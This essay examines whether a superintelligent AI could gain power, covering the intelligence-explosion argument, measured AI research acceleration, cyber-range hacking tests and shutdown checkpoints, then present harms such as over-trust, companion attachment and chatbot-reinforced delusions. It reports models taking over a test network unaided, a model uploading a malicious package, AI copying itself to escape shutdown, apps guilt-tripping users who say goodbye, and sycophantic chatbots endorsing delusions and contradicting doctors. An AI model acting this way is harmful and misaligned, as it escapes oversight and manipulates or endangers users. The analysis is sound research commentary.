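An AI system with dangerous goals could do little harm if it had no power to pursue them. Mueller thinks that people who warn of catastrophe take this power for granted, as if a machine that could outthink everyone could also do whatever it liked. The idea that an all-powerful AI is coming soon combines three claims:

- AI will become far more capable than people.
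- A far more capable AI would have power over the physical world.
- This will happen soon.

Disproving any one of these claims would rule out an all-powerful machine, but a machine could still do enormous harm with much less than unlimited power.

### The intelligence explosion

The best-known reason to expect AI to go far beyond human ability, rather than level off near it, is still Good's 1965 argument that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

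Machines that design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because the total improvement could stay small even if the machines kept improving forever. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 50% better, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as good as the original (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × ...). Suppose instead that every redesign doubles the machine's performance, and that the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total time (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) never exceeds two years, so in theory performance would pass any given level before then. Good's argument does not show which of these cases is closer to the truth. That depends on whether better machines speed up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

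Mueller disputes an earlier step in the argument, objecting that nobody has defined "general" intelligence, so it is unclear what a machine with a limitless amount of it would have. He also holds that a machine can teach itself only where there is a clear measure of success. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won, and so which moves helped. There is no such measure for bringing up a child or governing a country.

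The complaint about definitions is fair, but Good's loop can start with a machine that is good at improving AI, even if it lacks general intelligence and is useless with children. AI research also has many clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs faster or a new training method reduces a model's errors. Mueller's point about self-teaching therefore leaves room for rapid progress in AI research, where Good's argument most depends on it. The point applies better to parts of research that nobody can score automatically, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

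### A faster laboratory

The best evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from Anthropic, where a small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

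"Twice as fast" means that scores now rise about twice as much in a year as they used to. The public part of the estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The faster rise does not mean that the models are twice as intelligent, a claim that has no meaning on this index because it has no unit of intelligence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. According to Lorica, estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

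Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading.

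The estimate partly fits Mueller's view, since much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where he would expect machines to learn well. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work also fit, because models did worst at tasks that called for judgement. But if AI is already responsible for most of the speed-up in AI research, a lack of clear measures has not prevented the loop from starting.

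Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, tried to work out how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If computing power is growing no faster than before, software has to improve by more than twice its old rate to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
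2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in software grows only with the square root of labour. To go two or three times as fast, a company needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is close. Such self-estimates are weak evidence, though, and the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. The table below repeats the first two steps for different speed-ups, assuming that computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

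| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress required | Research labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

At the low end of METR's range, AI would be a useful assistant, while at the high end it would do the work of a laboratory many times the size of Anthropic's.

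Cotra's result is alarming, as she says, but it also gives sceptics some support. In her model, ten times as much thinking produces only twice as much progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need chips and electricity. If she is roughly right, Good was wrong to treat the design of machines as a purely intellectual activity. A figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points the same way. The company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but progress is nowhere near eight times as fast.

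Harder problems and scarce chips slow progress, but better models could add more than enough labour to compensate. If the acceleration compounds in this way, Cotra writes, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

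There is now real evidence of a feedback loop in AI research, which there was not when Mueller first described his three fallacies. But one year of acceleration at one company is still a weak basis for predicting an intelligence explosion.

### What a gigawatt can compute

Mueller argues that intelligence would not make a machine all-powerful, because calculating is different from acting. However clever a machine is, it needs energy, hardware and a way to move things, and somebody has to supply and pay for these.

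Physics does set a limit to how much a machine can compute. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this gives

*E* = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

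A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, or 10⁹ joules every second. It therefore allows at most

10⁹ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹

erasures a second. (A computer that never erased anything could in principle escape the limit, but nobody has built a useful one.)

That number is finite, so no machine running on a gigawatt can have infinite intelligence, but the limit is too high to offer much reassurance. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what a human brain does, though he stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is an invented but cautious figure, a gigawatt at Landauer's limit would support 3.5 × 10²⁹ / 10¹⁸, or about 350 billion brains' worth of computation, more than forty times the number of people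 alive.

Real chips are far from the limit. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. A gigawatt would therefore run about 1.4 million of them, which by Carlsmith's estimate would match 1.4 million brains. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the same gigawatt could power 50 million brains. By this rough measure, brains are still much more energy-efficient than chips, but a company can build more power stations. If computing power were all that research required, even one gigawatt would support the equivalent of 1.4 million researchers who never sleep, which would be a formidable organisation.

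Operations per second are not a measure of intelligence. The calculation shows only that the laws of physics rule out infinite power but allow far more than people have. Showing that AI will stay within human limits would require a different argument.

Mueller's economic limits are more promising for that purpose, because they apply well before the physical ones. A data centre needs chips from a few specialised factories, electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. Those who provide these can refuse to do so. In a very small example of such a limit, Claude Mythos 5 could not get the money for a phone number, which slowed it down but did not stop it.

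### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the most careful version of the economic argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world gradually, through human institutions, and that people can stay in charge of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

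"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and saw the gains only after they redesigned the whole building around many small ones. Hospitals, courts and airlines are slower still because mistakes there can kill or ruin people. Before a hospital can use a diagnostic model to help patients, it has to test the model, insure it and train its staff.

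Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is different from control. People today have no better brains than people of several thousand years ago, but tools and institutions give them far more power over their surroundings. Similarly, what an AI system can do in the world depends largely on what people connect it to. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want developers and users to limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor and audit it, and install fail-safes, much as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

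Chess illustrates the difference between intelligence and power, because no amount of intelligence can save a position that is already lost. A perfect player left with only a king would lose to any competent beginner who still had a queen and two rooks.

But people who take the danger seriously can also use chess to argue that an AI would only need an advantage over the people trying to stop it, which is far less than omnipotence. A chess program that starts with the same pieces as the world champion wins every time by making somewhat better moves. An AI might also get the resources it needs. Companies are now giving AI systems passwords, bank accounts and control over other software, because an agent without them is not very useful.

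Slow adoption is also a weaker safeguard in some places than in others. A hospital has to answer to regulators and patients, but an AI company can start using its own model almost immediately. The loop that METR studied runs almost entirely inside one firm, so the caution of hospitals does not slow it. Criminals don't wait for a safety review either. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will take a long time to transform medicine, but they are wrong if they mean that every route by which AI could acquire power will be as slow.

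### The network tests

Breaking into computers is one such route, because it turns skill at writing software into control over other people's property without robots. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company.

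AISI then built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose design has been through a security review. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. A model has to find a weakness that the testers did not know they had created.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the results as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's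 fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The absence of a security team probably matters most for the question of power, because an unwatched attacker can try every way in without worrying about being detected.

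Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 20% chance of catching the intruder in any given hour. Even in its fastest run, the model would then stay undetected for long enough only about 31% of the time (0.8 to the power of 5.3). But runs are cheap, and an attacker who could afford three attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success if the defenders learned nothing from the failures. Real defenders would learn something, and they can use AI too.

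The tests are therefore strong evidence of a skill but weaker evidence of power. They do undermine an assumption behind Mueller's and similar arguments, that people decide what a machine has access to. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give a system only the access it needs works if the system cannot obtain more by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra could obtain more, at least on this network and with nobody watching. A five-hour simulation cannot show whether it could keep control of a real company's network for a month against staff who could disconnect equipment.

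### Checkpoints

The most popular answer to the fear of superintelligence is that people could turn the machine off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if a machine were trying to wipe them out and would shut it down. But by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of how people might use it. Steven Pinker's solution to a tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one.

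Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to make or allow several things:

- They would have to build it.
- They would have to lose control of the resources it runs on.
- They would have to automate the whole economy, so that it no longer needed human workers.
- They would have to let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction.
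- They would have to fail to shut it down.

According to this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they could step in at each point. Blake Richards and three co-authors add that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive in the meantime, since it would depend on them for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues think that once a superintelligence is built, every remaining checkpoint is weak. They argue that such a machine could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, hack into military networks, and store copies of itself where nobody could delete them all. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do terrible damage.

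This reply moves too quickly from Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, to a list of things that it would succeed in doing. A system could be far better than people at persuasion and still fail to persuade some of them, just as the best barrister in the country still loses cases. Markets are hard to predict partly because the information needed does not exist yet. Mueller could fairly say that the reply assumes omnipotence again without stating it. The network tests support the claim about hacking much better than the other claims.

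The argument for checkpoints also has a weakness, which is that safeguards may not fail independently. If five safeguards each had an 80% chance of working and did fail independently, all five would fail only 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000 cases. But if there were also a 10% chance of a common cause that defeats them all, the chance of total failure would be just over 10%, and adding more safeguards would barely lower it. Misplaced trust in a machine is a plausible common cause, because people who are satisfied that a system is safe will give it resources, let it run more of the economy, and see no reason to switch it off.

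Swoboda and colleagues see more hope in choosing not to build a superintelligence at all. But they doubt that people would recognise in time that they were about to build something dangerous, and that they would then agree not to, both of which this choice requires. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

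Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

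METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. So even with a written definition, internal data and an outside reviewer, people could disagree for months about whether they had reached a checkpoint. They did notice the possible crossing well before any catastrophe, which is somewhat reassuring, but noticing is the easier half of what the argument requires.

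### How near

Forecasts differ enormously, partly because they are about different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, when they expected AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

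The assumption makes the dates earlier, much as leaving out the answer "never" did for Americans' forecasts in the 2023 AIMS survey. An expert who thinks there is an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century, and who gives 2050 as the halfway point, is giving only a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050.

The milestone is also very demanding, because weak performance in a single occupation is enough to delay it. AI could be better than nearly everyone at programming, mathematics and AI research in 2030 and still fall short of the milestone in 2049 because it was mediocre at diplomacy. Good's argument depends more on when AI surpasses AI researchers than on when it surpasses diplomats.

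Anthropic asked a much narrower question in its August 2026 survey, published that October as *The AI expectations gap*. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. An AI could make such a discovery without being competent at everything else, so a person could consistently agree with Anthropic's staff about 2030 and with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts about 2050.

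People who work at an AI company are not neutral judges of its prospects. They tend to join because they expect great things, and many will become richer if investors agree. They have also used unreleased models. The survey alone cannot show how much each of these factors influences their views.

It does contain one result that bears on the critics' account of where such expectations come from. Staff and public largely agreed about what AI could already do. If high expectations came from an inflated view of present chatbots, the staff should have had a much more inflated view than the public, and they did not. The two groups apparently differ about how fast AI will improve. (The survey asked about abilities, so the groups may still differ about whether chatbots have minds.)

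Both surveys came before METR's estimate and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the answers might be different now. Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But insiders can also be too optimistic by many decades, as Simon was in 1960, and Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive.

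None of these forecasts is about unlimited power. A machine that outperformed nine out of ten professionals in every office job would still depend on others for electricity. Critics have a strong case when they deny that an omnipotent machine is near, but a much weaker one if they mean that AI will not soon surpass people in the fields that matter most for its own development. Cotra's extrapolation can be checked soon, since it implies superintelligence by about November 2027. The panel's median forecasts will take another two decades to check.

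## Present harms, including those of treating chatbots as people

Critics who want less talk of superintelligence point to harms that AI systems already cause. Several of these would be just as bad if nobody mistook chatbots for people. Others, such as emotional dependence on a companion app, may happen partly because people treat chatbots as people. The evidence on this second group is newer and harder to interpret.

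### Labelling, biased scores and fraud

In January 2023 Time magazine reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violent and sexual text to train a filter that would keep similar material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading passages about child abuse, murder and torture. All four workers Time interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

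Workers in Nairobi have since organised. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had done such work for Facebook, TikTok or OpenAI voted to form a union, and that July former OpenAI labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there over the dismissal of Facebook moderators whom Sama had employed. The case matters to labellers too, because it tests whether a foreign company is responsible for work it buys through a contractor.

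Biased decisions often come from systems that are not chatbots. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and the hospitals treated high predicted costs as a sign of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

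Fraudsters use AI to imitate particular people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like senior colleagues and transferred about $25 million to the criminals who had faked them. The employee mistook a machine's output for a person, but he didn't know a machine was involved, so this was not anthropomorphism in the usual sense.

The three cases show that much of the damage would continue even if everyone stopped anthropomorphizing chatbots, but they cannot show how common such harms are.

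### Misplaced trust

People can also be harmed by believing what a chatbot tells them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, they gave a total of 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

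In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

| Condition | Correct answers |
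|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, giving correct answers | 71.0% |
| AI available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the damage, because many of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by about 25. Since roughly half of the advice was wrong, people with access to the AI averaged about 51%, which was better than people working alone. By these figures, an assistant would have helped on balance if it was right more than about 36% of the time (14.3 / (14.3 + 25.2)). The balance would be much less favourable for tasks that people usually get right on their own.

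The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with access to the AI were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Confidence was not clearly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each puzzle raised the share of faulty advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted more than half of it.

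Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback more directly. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong only 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time. Participants were not good at telling from the conversation alone that the advice was bad.

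None of this shows that people deferred to the AI because it seemed human. Shaw and Nave did not vary human-like cues, and people might copy a wrong answer from a calculator just as readily. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. If seeming human were the main source of trust, actual humans should have had the advantage. (The human advisers were other participants, who may simply have argued less well.)

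In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) report an experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial advice system whose design was made more or less human-like. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the system more human-like had more confidence in its competence, and so thought its advice less risky. Among people who knew more, those who found it more human-like saw more risk. Human-like design may therefore reassure the people least able to check the advice. But the analysis relies on participants' ratings of how human-like the system was, and some may have rated it higher because they already trusted it.

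Most of this evidence suggests that people defer to a chatbot because they think it is competent, just as people in the quiz took ChatGPT's advice more readily if they thought it was intelligent. Human-like design may make a chatbot seem more competent, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

### Attachment and dependence

Human-likeness matters more when people want company. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters that act as friends, mentors or romantic partners, and many users say these relationships help them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. A language model classified 25.4% of the posts as reporting a clear net benefit, 3.0% a clear net harm and 2.4% mixed effects. One user said the relationship had helped them drink less alcohol.

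The eight-to-one ratio of benefits to harms in these figures may not hold for users in general, because most posts reported neither and people who have had a bad experience are less likely to stay in a community for enthusiasts. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues more cautiously that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to it, so the outcome may be good, bad or neither.

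*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users in the United States. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. They also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives. But heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the amount of use was not in itself the problem. Loneliness could easily explain the main result, because lonely people have lower well-being and more reason to seek a companion.

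*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the same 439 users twice, about a year apart. Those who were heavily engaged with chatbots at first tended to remain so, and people who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The association through this path was tiny. People whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive were only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later. Later chatbot use and time with other people were also measured in the same survey, so the study cannot show which came first.

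A randomised trial can separate the effect of the chatbot from the kind of person who chooses it. The most informative one so far is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots ran on the same language model, but some were warm and others cold. The researchers controlled this as follows:

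1. They found a pattern of activity inside the network, *v*, that distinguished replies that sought a relationship from replies that avoided one. The former included jokes, expressions of emotion, personal disclosures and claims to have lived through things.
2. While the model was producing its replies, they changed its internal activity *h* to *h* + λ*v*.
3. They varied λ from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it extremely friendly. At 0 the model behaved as usual.

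This experiment partly tests the critics' explanation, because it changed a chatbot's manner while leaving its abilities much the same. Participants answered questions about attachment and consciousness, but not about superintelligence. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm compared with cold |
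|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

Human-like design can therefore cause both attachment and belief in machine consciousness. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the warm versions of the chatbot did not clearly change beliefs about whether AI is really conscious. Repeated contact apparently matters, so companion apps may lead at least some users to believe in machine consciousness, rather than only attracting people who already do.

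After four weeks, the warm versions had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. In 23% of participants' ratings, sadness at parting grew over the month while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a possible sign of dependence, though it does not amount to clinical addiction. They estimate that a warm chatbot produces one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one.

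Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, likewise found no overall harm. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Participants who anthropomorphized Replika more reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the scale measured only the size of the impact, not whether it was helpful or harmful.

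Ten minutes a day is very little compared with the hours some people spend with a companion chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another four-week trial, found that people who used a chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so this finding, like a survey's, doesn't establish that longer use caused these outcomes. The trials make it unlikely that brief daily use does much harm to the average adult, but they can't rule out serious harm to a heavy user or a child.

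One form of dependence comes directly from attributing feelings to a chatbot. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Linnea Laestadius and colleagues examined 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's emotional needs, occasionally at the expense of their own.

Some apps encourage this feeling. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. A language model played the user, chatting briefly and then saying it had to go. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at a secret. One example was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

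In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such messages increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactic reaches only people who say goodbye, though. De Freitas and colleagues also examined real conversations with three chatbots, one of them among the six apps, and found that 12% to 23% contained a farewell, depending on the chatbot. If farewells were as common on all six apps, users would see these messages in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations, and more often in long ones, where farewells are more common.

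### Delusions in long conversations

Some people have reportedly developed delusions while talking to a chatbot for weeks or months. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of such cases, proposes that three features of chatbots could combine to strengthen a false belief. A chatbot picks up the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to what the user has told it, and tends to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering people. If someone suspects that strangers are sending them coded messages, a chatbot might reply that they are right. Someone who sees the chatbot as an independent person may take its agreement as confirmation.

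Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases involving chatbots. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had apparently supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, a drug or other substance had brought on the episode, but the chatbot could still have done harm by making him less willing to accept treatment.

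Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot from the previous three months. Its replies said that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes. The messages are disturbing, but they don't establish why she became ill.

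Cases like these would occur even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. More than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week in 2025. At that rate, nearly 190,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder within a year, and some would talk to ChatGPT about their delusions. To show that chatbots increase the risk, researchers would have to find more cases among heavy users than among otherwise similar people. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion.

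This is partly why the name "AI psychosis" is controversial. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases in which intensive chatbot use occurs alongside delusional thinking, and suggests that the user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI-associated psychosis" describes psychosis that coincides in time with AI use, and is not an established diagnosis. Freire and colleagues add that such labels can blur clinical distinctions and contribute to public panic.

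Critics of the term "AI psychosis" are right that it suggests a cause nobody has demonstrated. But that uncertainty is a poor reason not to change the chatbots. Telling a manic person to ignore their doctor is dangerous whatever caused the mania, whether the advice comes from a friend or a chatbot.

### Who decided?

Talking about AI as a person can also protect the people responsible for it. Freire and colleagues warn that phrases such as "the AI decided" hide the choices of those who designed, bought and used a system. They cite research by Petersen and Almor, who found that whether AI was described as an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators.

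The hospital program is a clear example, because people chose to predict costs instead of illness, and hospitals chose to act on the scores. The statement "the algorithm discriminated" is true but leaves out these choices, and anyone who wants to fix the problem has to start with them.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse from Air Canada. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had read in a reply from the airline's chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

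"The AI decided" is sometimes a reasonable description. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, nobody at Anthropic had chosen that step. But people had built the model, given it the task and left the internet connection open, so the phrase is misleading if the inquiry stops there.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that month, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

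These are allegations. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It may be easier to prove that a company misdescribed its product than that a conversation made someone ill, because the clinical evidence can establish little about causes.

### Changing how chatbots behave

Most laws aimed at human-like design require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine. As Freire and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act requires this disclosure at the start of an interaction unless it is already clear. New York requires companion apps to disclose this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours during continued use. California requires a notice wherever a companion chatbot could mislead someone into thinking it is human, and repeated reminders for minors.

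Disclosure should help people who don't know they are talking to an AI, but it is less likely to prevent attachment. Participants in both the British trial and the Replika trial knew they were using AI, and many still grew attached to it or anthropomorphized it. New York's three-hour reminder would never have appeared in the British trial, where conversations lasted at most ten minutes.

Teaching people how the technology works may not be enough either. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students spent a week learning to program Amazon's assistant Alexa. Afterwards, the students felt closer to Alexa and thought it was more intelligent, and they did not see it as significantly less human-like.

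The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested stronger measures, which Freire and colleagues also describe. A chatbot could regularly ask users to adjust its personality, as players do with a video game character, or interrupt its role to remind them that it is playing one. These ideas are sensible, but they need testing. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots and found little empirical work linking the effects of human-like cues to specific design rules.

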